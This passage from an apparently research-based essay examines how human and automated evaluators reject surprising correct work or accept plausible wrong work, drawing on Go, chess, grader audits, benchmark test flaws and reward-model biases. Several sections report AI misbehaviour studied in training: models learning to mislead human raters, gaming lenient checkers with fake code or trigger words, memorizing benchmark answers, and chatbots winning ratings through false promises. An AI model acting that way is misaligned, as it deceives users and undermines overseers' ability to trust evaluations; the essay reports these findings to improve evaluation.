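Nobody penalized AlphaGo for move 37, because its reinforcement learning used the results of games it played against itself, not commentators' reactions. The episode can show only what might have happened if people had rated each move. Their ratings would have been unreliable both because the move surprised them and because Redmond and his colleagues had trouble judging the position. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident of winning game 2 from the midpoint, while professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

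The result of a single game is also a poor measure of a single move. If every move by the winner earned +1 and every move by the loser earned −1, Lee's move 78 and AlphaGo's apparent blunder in game 5 would both have earned +1. AlphaGo's moves in the first half of game 4 would have earned −1, even though they gave it a strong position.

These mistakes tend to average out over many games. Suppose one move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the alternative gives 50 percent. One game with each gives almost no evidence of which is better. After about 5,000 games with each, the expected difference of 2 percentage points is twice its standard error. A program that plays millions of games against itself can learn from such small differences, especially if its value network generalizes from one position to similar ones.

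Averaging game results works better than averaging ratings from people who share an expectation, because a game's result depends on the rules, not on what anyone thinks of the moves. It does not guarantee good estimates for every position. AlphaGo had learned from results and still misjudged the position after move 78.

### How professionals came to play unfamiliar moves

After game 4 of the match, the Korean commentator Song Taegon said that people were rethinking moves they had regarded as undesirable or bad. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) gives an example from the following year, an early corner invasion at the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from each edge. Professionals had long considered this move poor because the textbook sequence gave the opponent too much influence.

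AlphaGo played the same invasion but left out the last exchanges of the textbook sequence. It still gained territory, and its opponent gained less influence. The traditional objection to the full sequence may have been sound, but it was a mistake to apply it to a different sequence that began the same way. Move 37 was easy to misjudge in a similar way because it looked like an ordinary shoulder hit on the wrong line.

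By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the new invasion in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, had also won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's openings, in which one player takes territory and lets the opponent build a powerful wall in exchange. But professionals could copy these moves without understanding them. In October, Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that the new tactics had not yet brought players consistent victories, perhaps because the players didn't know how to follow them up. An evaluator could likewise learn to approve a move because AlphaGo plays it, and then approve it in positions where it is wrong.

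### Measuring the quality and novelty of professional moves

Larger studies avoid the problem of choosing famous moves. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's choice gives a 60 percent chance and the player's gives 57 percent, the player has lost 3 percentage points. They also identified novel moves, which had not occurred in earlier games.

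Shin and colleagues found that Go players made significantly better decisions after programs surpassed people. Novel moves became more common and became associated with higher quality. A reviewer who had learned from older games to distrust novel moves would have been using an outdated rule by the end of the period. However, Shin and colleagues measured how new a move was in the historical record, not how much it surprised anyone, so we can't tell from their results how often experts would have rejected good moves.

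*Computers and chess masters* summarizes another analysis of Go games, by Choi and colleagues, that measured the size and timing of the improvement. Move quality was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones, so experts probably differ in how quickly they revise their expectations.

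Access to the program seems to have mattered more than hearing about AlphaGo's success. *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues with Go players in the Korean Army who could not use the program. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Army life may have limited their practice in other ways, but the comparison makes it less likely that everyone would have improved without the program.

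These studies used one program's estimates to judge moves that players may have learned from similar programs. A player could therefore score well by memorizing a program's choices. Shin and colleagues leave open how much of the improvement came from memorization and how much from adopting the program's reasoning. They also do not establish that novelty caused the better decisions.

Still, a strong program is a much better judge of Go than a human panel. Elo ratings are the usual measure of players' strength. When two ratings differ by d points, the weaker player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). No person has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. By this formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. The program's rating came from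 games against other programs, so the exact odds are uncertain.

### Teaching a program's ideas to chess grandmasters

Schut and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether experts can learn unfamiliar ideas from a program. They used AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games. They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that corresponded to chess concepts, and kept the concepts that another program could learn and that seemed absent from human play.

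Four top grandmasters first solved chess positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's moves. They could not solve the new positions just by remembering the answers they had seen. They had to recognize when an unfamiliar idea applied, which the professionals who copied AlphaGo's openings had found difficult.

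Four players are too few to show how large or lasting the benefit would be for other experts. All four received the teaching, so practice with this kind of puzzle may explain part of the gain. The scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, because its choice counted as the right answer. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games.

The grandmasters and the Go professionals were learning to choose their own moves, whereas an evaluator has to judge someone else's, often before seeing what follows. Researchers could test that skill by having experts rate unfamiliar good and bad moves before and after such teaching. Experts who had learned to recognize good moves would reject fewer of them without accepting more bad ones.

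## Judging work the evaluator could not have produced

Few evaluators can check their judgments against something like a superhuman Go program. A programmer reviewing a repair, or a language model grading a proof, may have to judge work they could not have produced. They can reject correct work because it is unfamiliar (a false rejection) or accept wrong work because it looks right (a false acceptance). An evaluator that accepts everything makes no false rejections, so the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

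*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) was an early warning about false acceptance. People had limited time to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems, and the researchers knew which answers were right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the models more convincing but not more accurate, so people accepted more wrong answers.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people assess answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The evidence is largely qualitative, so it helps to explain such mistakes but not to estimate how common they are.

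### Graders with known error rates

Researchers have measured both rates more often for automated graders. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key by fixed rules. A model judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is right. Gupta and Joshi collect these results for graders of mathematics, two of them on a set of problems called MATH-500:

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
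|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

*J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.*

The rule-based checker made only false rejections, because wrong answers rarely match the key but correct ones can take forms the rules do not cover. The model judge made twice as many false acceptances as false rejections. The reward model, by contrast, was strict. However, researchers had created the wrong answers it judged by corrupting correct ones, and such mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

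These averages can hide what happens on hard problems. *Variation in Verification* tested model judges that had no answer key and found that they rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. The judges also missed more of the mistakes made by stronger models, whose answers also contained fewer surface-level errors, the easiest kind to catch. A judge can therefore become too strict as problems get harder and too lenient as the models it judges improve.

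A 49 percent rejection rate does not show that surprise was the cause, because the judge may have been unable to follow the solutions whether or not their methods were unusual. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judgment error, which comes from a lack of knowledge or reasoning, from a judgment bias, which is a systematic change in the verdict when something irrelevant to the task changes and the quality stays the same. By this definition, a test for a bias against surprise has to vary how expected an answer is while holding its quality fixed. The paper's benchmark covers 12 biases, including length, confident tone and position, but not familiarity.

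The distinction is harder to apply to familiarity than to length. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples asks what someone meant by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The right answer is that the awkwardness remained. The wrong answer describes someone who overcame their shyness and started a conversation, as the usual idiom about breaking the ice would suggest. Zhou and colleagues count a preference for the wrong answer as a judgment error because the judge has misunderstood the sentence, but familiarity with the idiom may have caused the misunderstanding.

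There is some evidence that evaluators can judge work they could not have produced. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models wrote solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. Human annotators decided which steps were correct. On nearly all problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

This is a lower bar than it may seem. If 60 percent of the steps are correct, a judge that accepts every step is right 60 percent of the time. A model that beat that figure rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. This is real skill, since the models were checking their own mistakes, but a model can do this and still miss a large share of the wrong steps and reject a large share of the correct ones.

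### Tests written with one solution in mind

A programming test can reject an unfamiliar solution even if no judge is surprised by it. The tests for the pyreverse task, described at the beginning, import a function that a good repair does not need, so a good repair without that function fails.

That task was one of 138 in OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. The tests were too narrow in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks and too wide in another 18.8 percent, where they checked for features that weren't in the task description. One task with overly wide tests concerns a function in SymPy, a mathematics library. The original developers fixed three problems at once and wrote tests for all three, but the benchmark's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1 percent of the audited tasks had miscellaneous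 faults, bringing the flawed total to 59.4 percent.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full benchmark even if the 362 unaudited tasks had no faults. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so little room remained for genuine improvement. A higher score could also come from memorized solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, one of the first signs that it had seen the solutions in training.

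Human review had not removed the faults. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently examine each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. Reviewers can easily miss a narrow test because it looks reasonable to anyone who has the original solution in mind.

The same benchmark also accepts wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an automated attacker, in 28.5 percent of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, found a repair that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. When language models wrote new tests to close these gaps, 61.9 percent of them were defective and rejected even the original developers' repair.

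Stricter tests can therefore replace false acceptances with false rejections. Researchers ran a longer set of tests on one model's programs for MBPP, a set of programming problems. The original tests accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that the longer set rejected, but on inspection only about half of these accepted programs were wrong. Treating the longer tests as the truth would have made the original tests look about twice as lenient as they were.

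### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Checkers can make mistakes even on mathematical answers, which seem easier to check than programs. A program that compares text, for example, may not recognize that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measured such mistakes without relying on anyone's judgment, by rewriting a known correct answer in a way that cannot change its meaning. Any checker that rejected the new version had definitely made a false rejection. If an answer is instead rewritten so that its meaning does change, a checker that still accepts it has definitely made a false acceptance.

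In Gupta and Joshi's audit, the four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same equivalent rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which is an unexpected error for a rule-based checker.

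*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14 percent of correct answers from language models. The checkers did well when an answer's form closely matched the answer key and worse when answers varied more. On general science questions, they rejected between 42 and 65 percent of correct answers.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied rejections on a larger scale. They had a language model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems and collected 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, had marked wrong. Two other language models reviewed these rejections, and both marked the answer correct in 38.5 percent of cases. A manual check of 200 of those cases found only one mistake.

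This figure is the share of rejections that were false, which is different from the share of correct answers that were rejected. The model wrote at least a million answers, so Prime Verifier probably rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. The exact rate depends on how many answers Xu and colleagues excluded for lacking the required format.

The most common cause was ordinary language in either the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as writing a range of numbers as an interval instead of an inequality. None of these differences makes an answer worse, and they matter only because the people who wrote the checker did not anticipate them.

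### What these mistakes do to training

Xu and colleagues also trained models with rewards from Prime Verifier. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and if Prime Verifier rejected them all, the model learned nothing from that problem. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight answers on about 50 percent of problems, while the model judges did so on only 35 percent. So on roughly one problem in seven, the model had found a correct answer but received no credit for it.

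To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to review only the answers that Prime Verifier rejected. This added about 6 percent overhead to training. The table shows two models' accuracy after training with and without TinyV.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, without TinyV | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without TinyV | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
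| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement was on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. For the first model, the average gain on the other three tests was only 0.2 percentage points. But they scored HardVerify-Math with a language model and the other three tests with Prime Verifier, so they may have missed improvements on answers that Prime Verifier could not recognize.

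Xu and colleagues also trained the same two models on a different set of problems, with simple answers that a rule-based checker handles well. These models scored 53.0 and 55.8 percent on HardVerify-Math, lower than the models trained on harder-to-check problems with the faulty checker. The two sets of problems differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that accurate rewards on a narrow set of problems can be worse than flawed rewards on a broader one.

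Two differences may explain why final accuracy was lower without TinyV, while false rejections only delayed learning in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Egashira and colleagues' models could avoid rejection by dropping one formatting mark. In Xu and colleagues' problems, the unrecognized form varied, and the checker may not have accepted any natural form of some answers. Training also ended after a fixed number of passes through the problems, so a delay could have become a permanent loss.

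False acceptances did more damage in the arithmetic experiments. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a perfect checker. The model had learned to write Python-like code that nobody ran, followed by an arbitrary number. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. Rewarding a wrong answer is especially harmful if the model has to abandon a working method to produce it.

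A checker that accepted any answer close enough to the right number better illustrates the problem of work that merely looks right. After about 50 training steps, it accepted almost every wrong answer. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the model stopped improving. The false acceptance rate at the start of training would not have revealed this, because the model had not yet learned to produce near misses.

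Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with model judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the trained model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. In another study they cite, nearly empty answers like the opening phrase described earlier fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6 percent of the time and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent of the time. These models are older, but the results show that an answer may need very little content to look right.

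### Whether model judges favor predictable writing

Language models assign probabilities to words, so researchers can measure how surprising a text is to a model judge and test whether surprising text gets lower scores. Wataoka and colleagues reported in 2024 that model judges give higher scores than people do to text the judges can easily predict. They argued that this explains self-preference, the tendency of judges to favor their own writing.

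If people's comparisons contain a typicality bias, training on them might teach the judge the same bias. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this by following two families of small language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Both families start with a base model, then go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO, and OLMo-2 has a final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the model from each stage both as a writer of very short stories and as a judge of stories.

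The models' writing became more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini took 1,389 usable stories the models wrote and measured each one's average surprise per token under the other family's base model. After training, surprise was 7 to 9 percent lower for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 percent lower for Zephyr.

To measure taste, they gave each judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family and asked which was better. They recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each choice, averaged over both orders of presentation. They then fitted the formula

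probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length).

A negative b means the judge favors predictable stories. The table reverses the sign to show how many percentage points a story gains for being 1 nat per token more predictable. A nat is the unit of surprise when using natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

| Judge | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final stage |
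|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | +5.7 | +4.8 | +6.4 | +6.9 |
| Zephyr | −2.4 | −2.3 | −7.6 | Same as DPO |

The stories in a typical pair differed by only 0.3 to 0.4 nats, so even OLMo-2's final judge favored the more predictable story by less than 3 points. Training added less than half a point of that preference. These estimates come from only ten story prompts, so they are also consistent with training having added up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

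The result concerns only what training adds, so judges may still prefer predictable text. OLMo-2's base model already had a small preference for it. Each pair contained stories from two different training stages, which makes a preference for predictable writing hard to distinguish from a preference for the later model's writing for other reasons. Average surprise per word is also a narrow measure, because a story with an original plot can use ordinary sentences.

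Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to remove the first problem by having one model write stories that differed only in predictability, but they could not. Asking for an improbable story did not make the writing less predictable. Making the model choose its words more randomly did, but some of the stories then contradicted themselves. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that marks down unpredictable stories may therefore be right, and a fair test needs surprising stories that are also good.

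Training had its clearest effect when Nik Khah and Bahreini instead asked which of two texts was "more creative". Both base models nearly always chose a story over the same words in random order. No trained judge did so reliably, and Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. It seems to have treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". A developer who tried to cancel a bias against surprise by asking a judge to reward creativity could end up rewarding nonsense.

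Reward models have stronger biases toward some other surface features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. They compared the choices of reward models and model judges with the majority choice of three people. The models disagreed with people in 39.4 percent of cases, and the reward models disagreed more than half the time when the added feature was jargon or vagueness.

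These features fit better with the second failure, since technical language can make an answer look expert and vague claims are hard to prove wrong. They are different from familiarity, and jargon is probably less predictable than plain words. Some of the bias came from the training data, in which people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two answers used one. Training on additional pairs in which the altered answer lost reduced the disagreement to 32.5 percent, so most of it remained.

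### Judges that overlook their own failures

Language models judge their own outputs more favorably even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models simple yes-or-no questions about outputs, such as whether a program passes a particular test, and could check every answer automatically. Among outputs that failed, they divided the rate at which a judge passed its own by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

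On programming problems, eight of the 12 judges had ratios reliably above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. A ratio of 20 does not mean GPT-5 was a poor judge, and it answered 97 percent of the questions correctly. A judge that passes 20 percent of its own failures and 1 percent of other models' failures would also have a ratio of 20. On a test of following instructions, only two judges had ratios reliably above 1.

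Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model usually corrects the faults it notices while writing a program, so those that remain are the ones it is worst at noticing. It could miss them again as a judge even if the program's wording had no effect on it. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference is related to how well a judge can recognize its own output. But a model might recognize its own text by how predictable it is, so recognition may not be separate from familiarity.

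Taking a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Self-preference was also weaker when judges assessed one output at a time than when they compared their own output directly with another model's. In training, a model that judges its own work may reward mistakes it cannot detect, while a stricter judge would at least push it to change.

### A typical picture against a correct one

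The clearest comparison between familiar mistakes and unfamiliar correct work is in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026), which uses 45,400 pairs of computer-generated images. In one pair, the prompt calls for a pond, an animal beside it and a single small branch farther back. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, which is a more typical animal, but the branch is wrong. An evaluator passes if it scores the correct image higher.

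Six people and a range of automated evaluators judged the same 900 pairs. PickScore and ImageReward are reward models trained on human feedback, and CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches a text.

| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

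*Share of pairs in which the evaluator favored the correct image.*

An evaluator that missed the branch and had no preference about the animal would choose correctly about half the time. PickScore and CLIPScore did much worse than that, so they seem to have favored typical images. The two sets of images had almost equal visual quality, so quality is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it scored each image separately and Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures. Some of its failures may only mean that it missed the detail.

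The people did well here because they were answering a precise question about which image matched the prompt. PickScore learned from people's preferences between images, which need not depend on one branch in the background. If developers asked the same people only which image they liked, the resulting reward might also favor typical images.

Roy and colleagues also trained an evaluator on 12,000 such pairs, and it chose correctly 91 to 98 percent of the time. But in every training pair, the less typical image was correct. The evaluator could have succeeded by learning to prefer less typical images, which would make it unreliable whenever the typical image is correct. To rule this out, the training data would also need pairs in which the typical image is correct.

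### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean to judge work that surprises them. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean version. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. Lean checks only whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so a new construction has to meet the same standard as a familiar one, regardless of how likely it seemed to work.

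People must still confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every variable takes one of k values. Each constraint links two variables, and fixing either one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. The conjecture says that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is some k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold together from puzzles where at most a fraction δ can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

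Suppose a formal version of the conjecture left out the words "exactly one" and allowed several acceptable values. That version would follow from results that mathematicians proved in the 1990s. Lean would accept a correct proof of it, but the proof would not settle the conjecture. A specialist can catch this mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, without following the new construction. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, and a specialist who knows the question can do it even if they did not expect the answer.

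Mistakes in formal statements are common enough to matter when AI systems work through large collections of problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections for Lean and similar work that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by a mechanical proof. Some statements were empty, so a system gets credit for proving nothing. For example, any claim about every whole number that is both even and odd is true, because no such numbers exist. Other statements were impossible to prove, so even a system that understood the intended problem perfectly would fail. The two failures of human evaluators can therefore recur when someone translates a problem into formal language.

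Formal checks can improve training even when the translation is imperfect. In one method Gupta and Joshi describe, a model answers a problem many times, and a program translates the most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean. About 15 percent of the answers that passed were wrong. Models trained this way did about as well on nine tests as models trained with the known answers, averaging 35.40 compared with 35.56 in one comparison. The method rewards a popular answer only if a proof supports it, whereas majority-vote training without such a check can reward a popular mistake indefinitely.

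## Collecting and correcting feedback so that surprise is not scored as error

Developers can test whether an evaluator confuses surprise with error, even though they can rarely replace its judgments with formal proofs. They define error by its consequences, record what evaluators expect, build a set of test items, and compare how often evaluators reject correct items they expected with how often they reject correct items they did not expect. The result helps developers choose a remedy.

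### Define error by its consequences

An error is an action that serves the goal less well than an available alternative, so developers have to look at what an action leads to. For the pyreverse task, that means running the repaired tool and checking that the diagrams use the type hints, whatever the new functions are called. *SynAct* (2026) looks for decisions that separate an AI agent's successful runs from its failed ones. It similarly requires determining the outcome from the resulting state of the environment rather than from the agent's actions.

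*SynAct* also warns that a decision can go together with good outcomes without causing them, because a hidden factor may influence both. Where possible, developers should try the action and its main alternatives several times each from the same starting point and compare the average results. They should also write down the goal before anyone sees what the agent did. Otherwise, an evaluator who dislikes an unfamiliar action can invent a requirement that the action doesn't meet.

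### Ask for predictions before showing the action

Evaluators should see the situation before they see what the agent did, and say how likely they think each possible action is. For a software repair, the options might be three common approaches and "something else". Developers can then calculate each evaluator's surprise from the probability they gave to the agent's actual choice. Asking separately which action would be best keeps evaluators' predictions apart from their beliefs about what the agent ought to do.

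The timing matters because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was predictable once it has happened. But people who have just made a prediction may judge an action more harshly if it contradicts that prediction. To avoid this, developers can collect predictions from some evaluators and ratings from others in the same group. This shows only the group's average expectations, which is enough for a set of test items but not for correcting one person's ratings.

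With a model judge, developers can compute the probability it assigns to an answer, though this measures the wording more than the method.

### Build a probe set with all four cases

A probe set consists of test items that developers already know to be right or wrong and whose expectedness they have measured. Both the right and the wrong items must include expected and unexpected ones.

The image benchmark by Roy and colleagues shows how to build two of these cases, correct but atypical images and typical but wrong ones. Language models wrote descriptions of simple scenes. For a scene with a bird, the correct description might name a penguin, while the wrong one names a robin and changes one detail of the layout. Two other models screened the descriptions, and three image generators drew the 8,225 sets that remained. Two vision models then scored each image from 1 to 10 against its own description,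 and a pair was kept only if both models gave both images at least 8. The models never compared the two images, so the screening did not depend on which one they preferred.

A trained person rescored 900 images and disagreed with 14 percent of the decisions to keep or drop an image. If a similar share of a probe set's "correct" items were wrong, developers could not rely on a measured false-rejection rate of 5 percent. They therefore need stronger checks on probe items than on ordinary training data.

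Adding a robin in the right layout and a penguin in the wrong one would complete the four cases. Every scene would appear in all four, which would keep the difficulty similar across them. Each evaluator should see only one version of a scene, or the pattern across versions will reveal the answer.

Unexpected correct items are the hardest to find. Nik Khah and Bahreini point out that human writing is not the most predictable text a model could produce, so being hard to predict is not a defect in itself. But random word choice is a poor way to create these items, since it made some of their stories contradict themselves. Better sources are valid proofs that use rare techniques and unusual programs that pass thorough tests. Developers should hide these items among ordinary work and replace them regularly, because evaluators will come to expect a method they keep seeing.

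### Compare false-rejection rates

Suppose an evaluator rejects 5 percent of expected correct items and 20 percent of unexpected correct ones. A standard formula gives the number of items needed in each case to detect the difference:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.20 and p̄ = 0.125,

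n = [1.96 × 0.468 + 0.84 × 0.456]² / 0.15² ≈ 75.1,

which rounds up to 76 items per case. On average, the evaluator would reject about 4 of the 76 expected items and 15 of the unexpected ones. A more cautious version of the test, with a continuity correction, needs about 88 per case. Smaller differences need far more items, and detecting 5 percent against 10 percent takes about 435. A probe set with 76 items in each of the four cases has 304.

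The formula assumes independent judgments. If four people each rate the same 19 items, they produce 76 ratings, but a confusing item is likely to mislead several raters. If ratings of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for shared errors, the 76 ratings are equivalent to only about 30 independent ones. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the variance of an estimate from m independently chosen raters falls in proportion to 1/m. But this applies to opinion about a single item, and extra raters cannot show how people would judge other items.

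Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Who Judges Matters*, where AI models made 9,312 judgments on only 194 prompts. They estimated the uncertainty of their main result by resampling whole prompts instead of single judgments. Developers can resample probe items in the same way, and should also allow for some raters being stricter than others.

An evaluator's scores on the wrong items show what kind of problem the evaluator has. The table compares two hypothetical evaluators who both reject 20 percent of unexpected correct items.

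| Share rejected | Expected items, both evaluators | Unexpected items, evaluator A | Unexpected items, evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong items | 60% | 85% | 40% |

Evaluator A applies a stricter standard to unfamiliar work but can still tell correct work from incorrect work, so a statistical correction may be enough. Evaluator B has trouble judging whether unfamiliar work is correct and needs better information or help from someone else.

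### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | When it fits | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate again after the outcome | Outcomes come soon, or developers can simulate them | Delay, luck and hindsight bias | Tested against misleading advice, not surprise |
| Offer "unexpected, cannot tell" | Evaluators recognize the limits of their knowledge | Less feedback on unfamiliar actions | Proposal |
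| Ask the agent for its reasons | Someone can check the reasons | Wrong explanations can persuade | Proposal, with a proven limit |
| Send surprising actions to an independent check | A reliable test or specialist is available | Expense, and unsurprising errors slip through | Similar checks tested on rejected answers |
| Estimate the surprise term and remove it | Evaluators differ in what they expect | Overcorrection rewards novelty | Estimation tested, removal not |
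| Calibrate brain decoders on unexpected correct actions | Experimenters control the agent's behavior | Longer calibration | Proposal |
| Give brain signals less weight | The agent has another reward | Less guidance from the signals | Tested with recorded signals, not with surprise |

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested ratings given after the outcome. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see all the product details. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another from ratings given after a simulation showed the result of the shopper's decision. Language models played the shoppers and raters during training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

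| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects from the purchase, so a chatbot can raise it with false promises. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so false promises no longer helped the chatbot.

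An evaluator who scores surprise as error makes the opposite mistake and expects too little. The experiment could hardly correct this, because only people who bought something learned whether it met their requirement. A shopper wrongly put off a good product had no reason to change the rating. To correct false rejections, developers also have to show evaluators the results of rejected actions, which means carrying them out or simulating them. A simulator built from familiar behavior may be least accurate for these surprising actions.

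Some outcomes take years or never become known, and a good decision can turn out badly by chance. Hindsight bias can also make a lucky action look wise. Showing evaluators several simulated outcomes reduces the effect of luck, and keeping their ratings from before and after they see the outcomes shows how much their judgment changed. Neither measure removes hindsight bias. To avoid it, developers could ask another evaluator to judge the decision using only what the agent could have known at the time.

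An "unexpected, cannot tell" option lets evaluators report surprise without marking the action as an error. In the earlier example of an agent that errs in 5 percent of 1,000 actions, 190 correct actions and 40 errors surprise the evaluator. If the evaluator chose this option for all 230, the false rejections would disappear, but so would 40 justified ones. If developers then discarded those 230 answers, the reward model would have to estimate the value of unfamiliar actions from familiar ones. The option therefore works best when developers send those actions for a further check.

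In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare routes in a delivery game. People could answer "can't tell", but the researchers left those answers out of their data. Their experiments show that developers can change the standard people use. They tried to make participants judge a route either by the points it earned or by its regret, which is how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Training people in either standard brought their answers closer to it. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some standards and settings.

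Regret is closer to the definition of error, but it was harder to teach. When participants trained in one game and then judged another, only the points standard carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. An instruction such as "judge whether this works, not whether you would have done it" might reduce false rejections, but developers would need to test it with probe items from the task.

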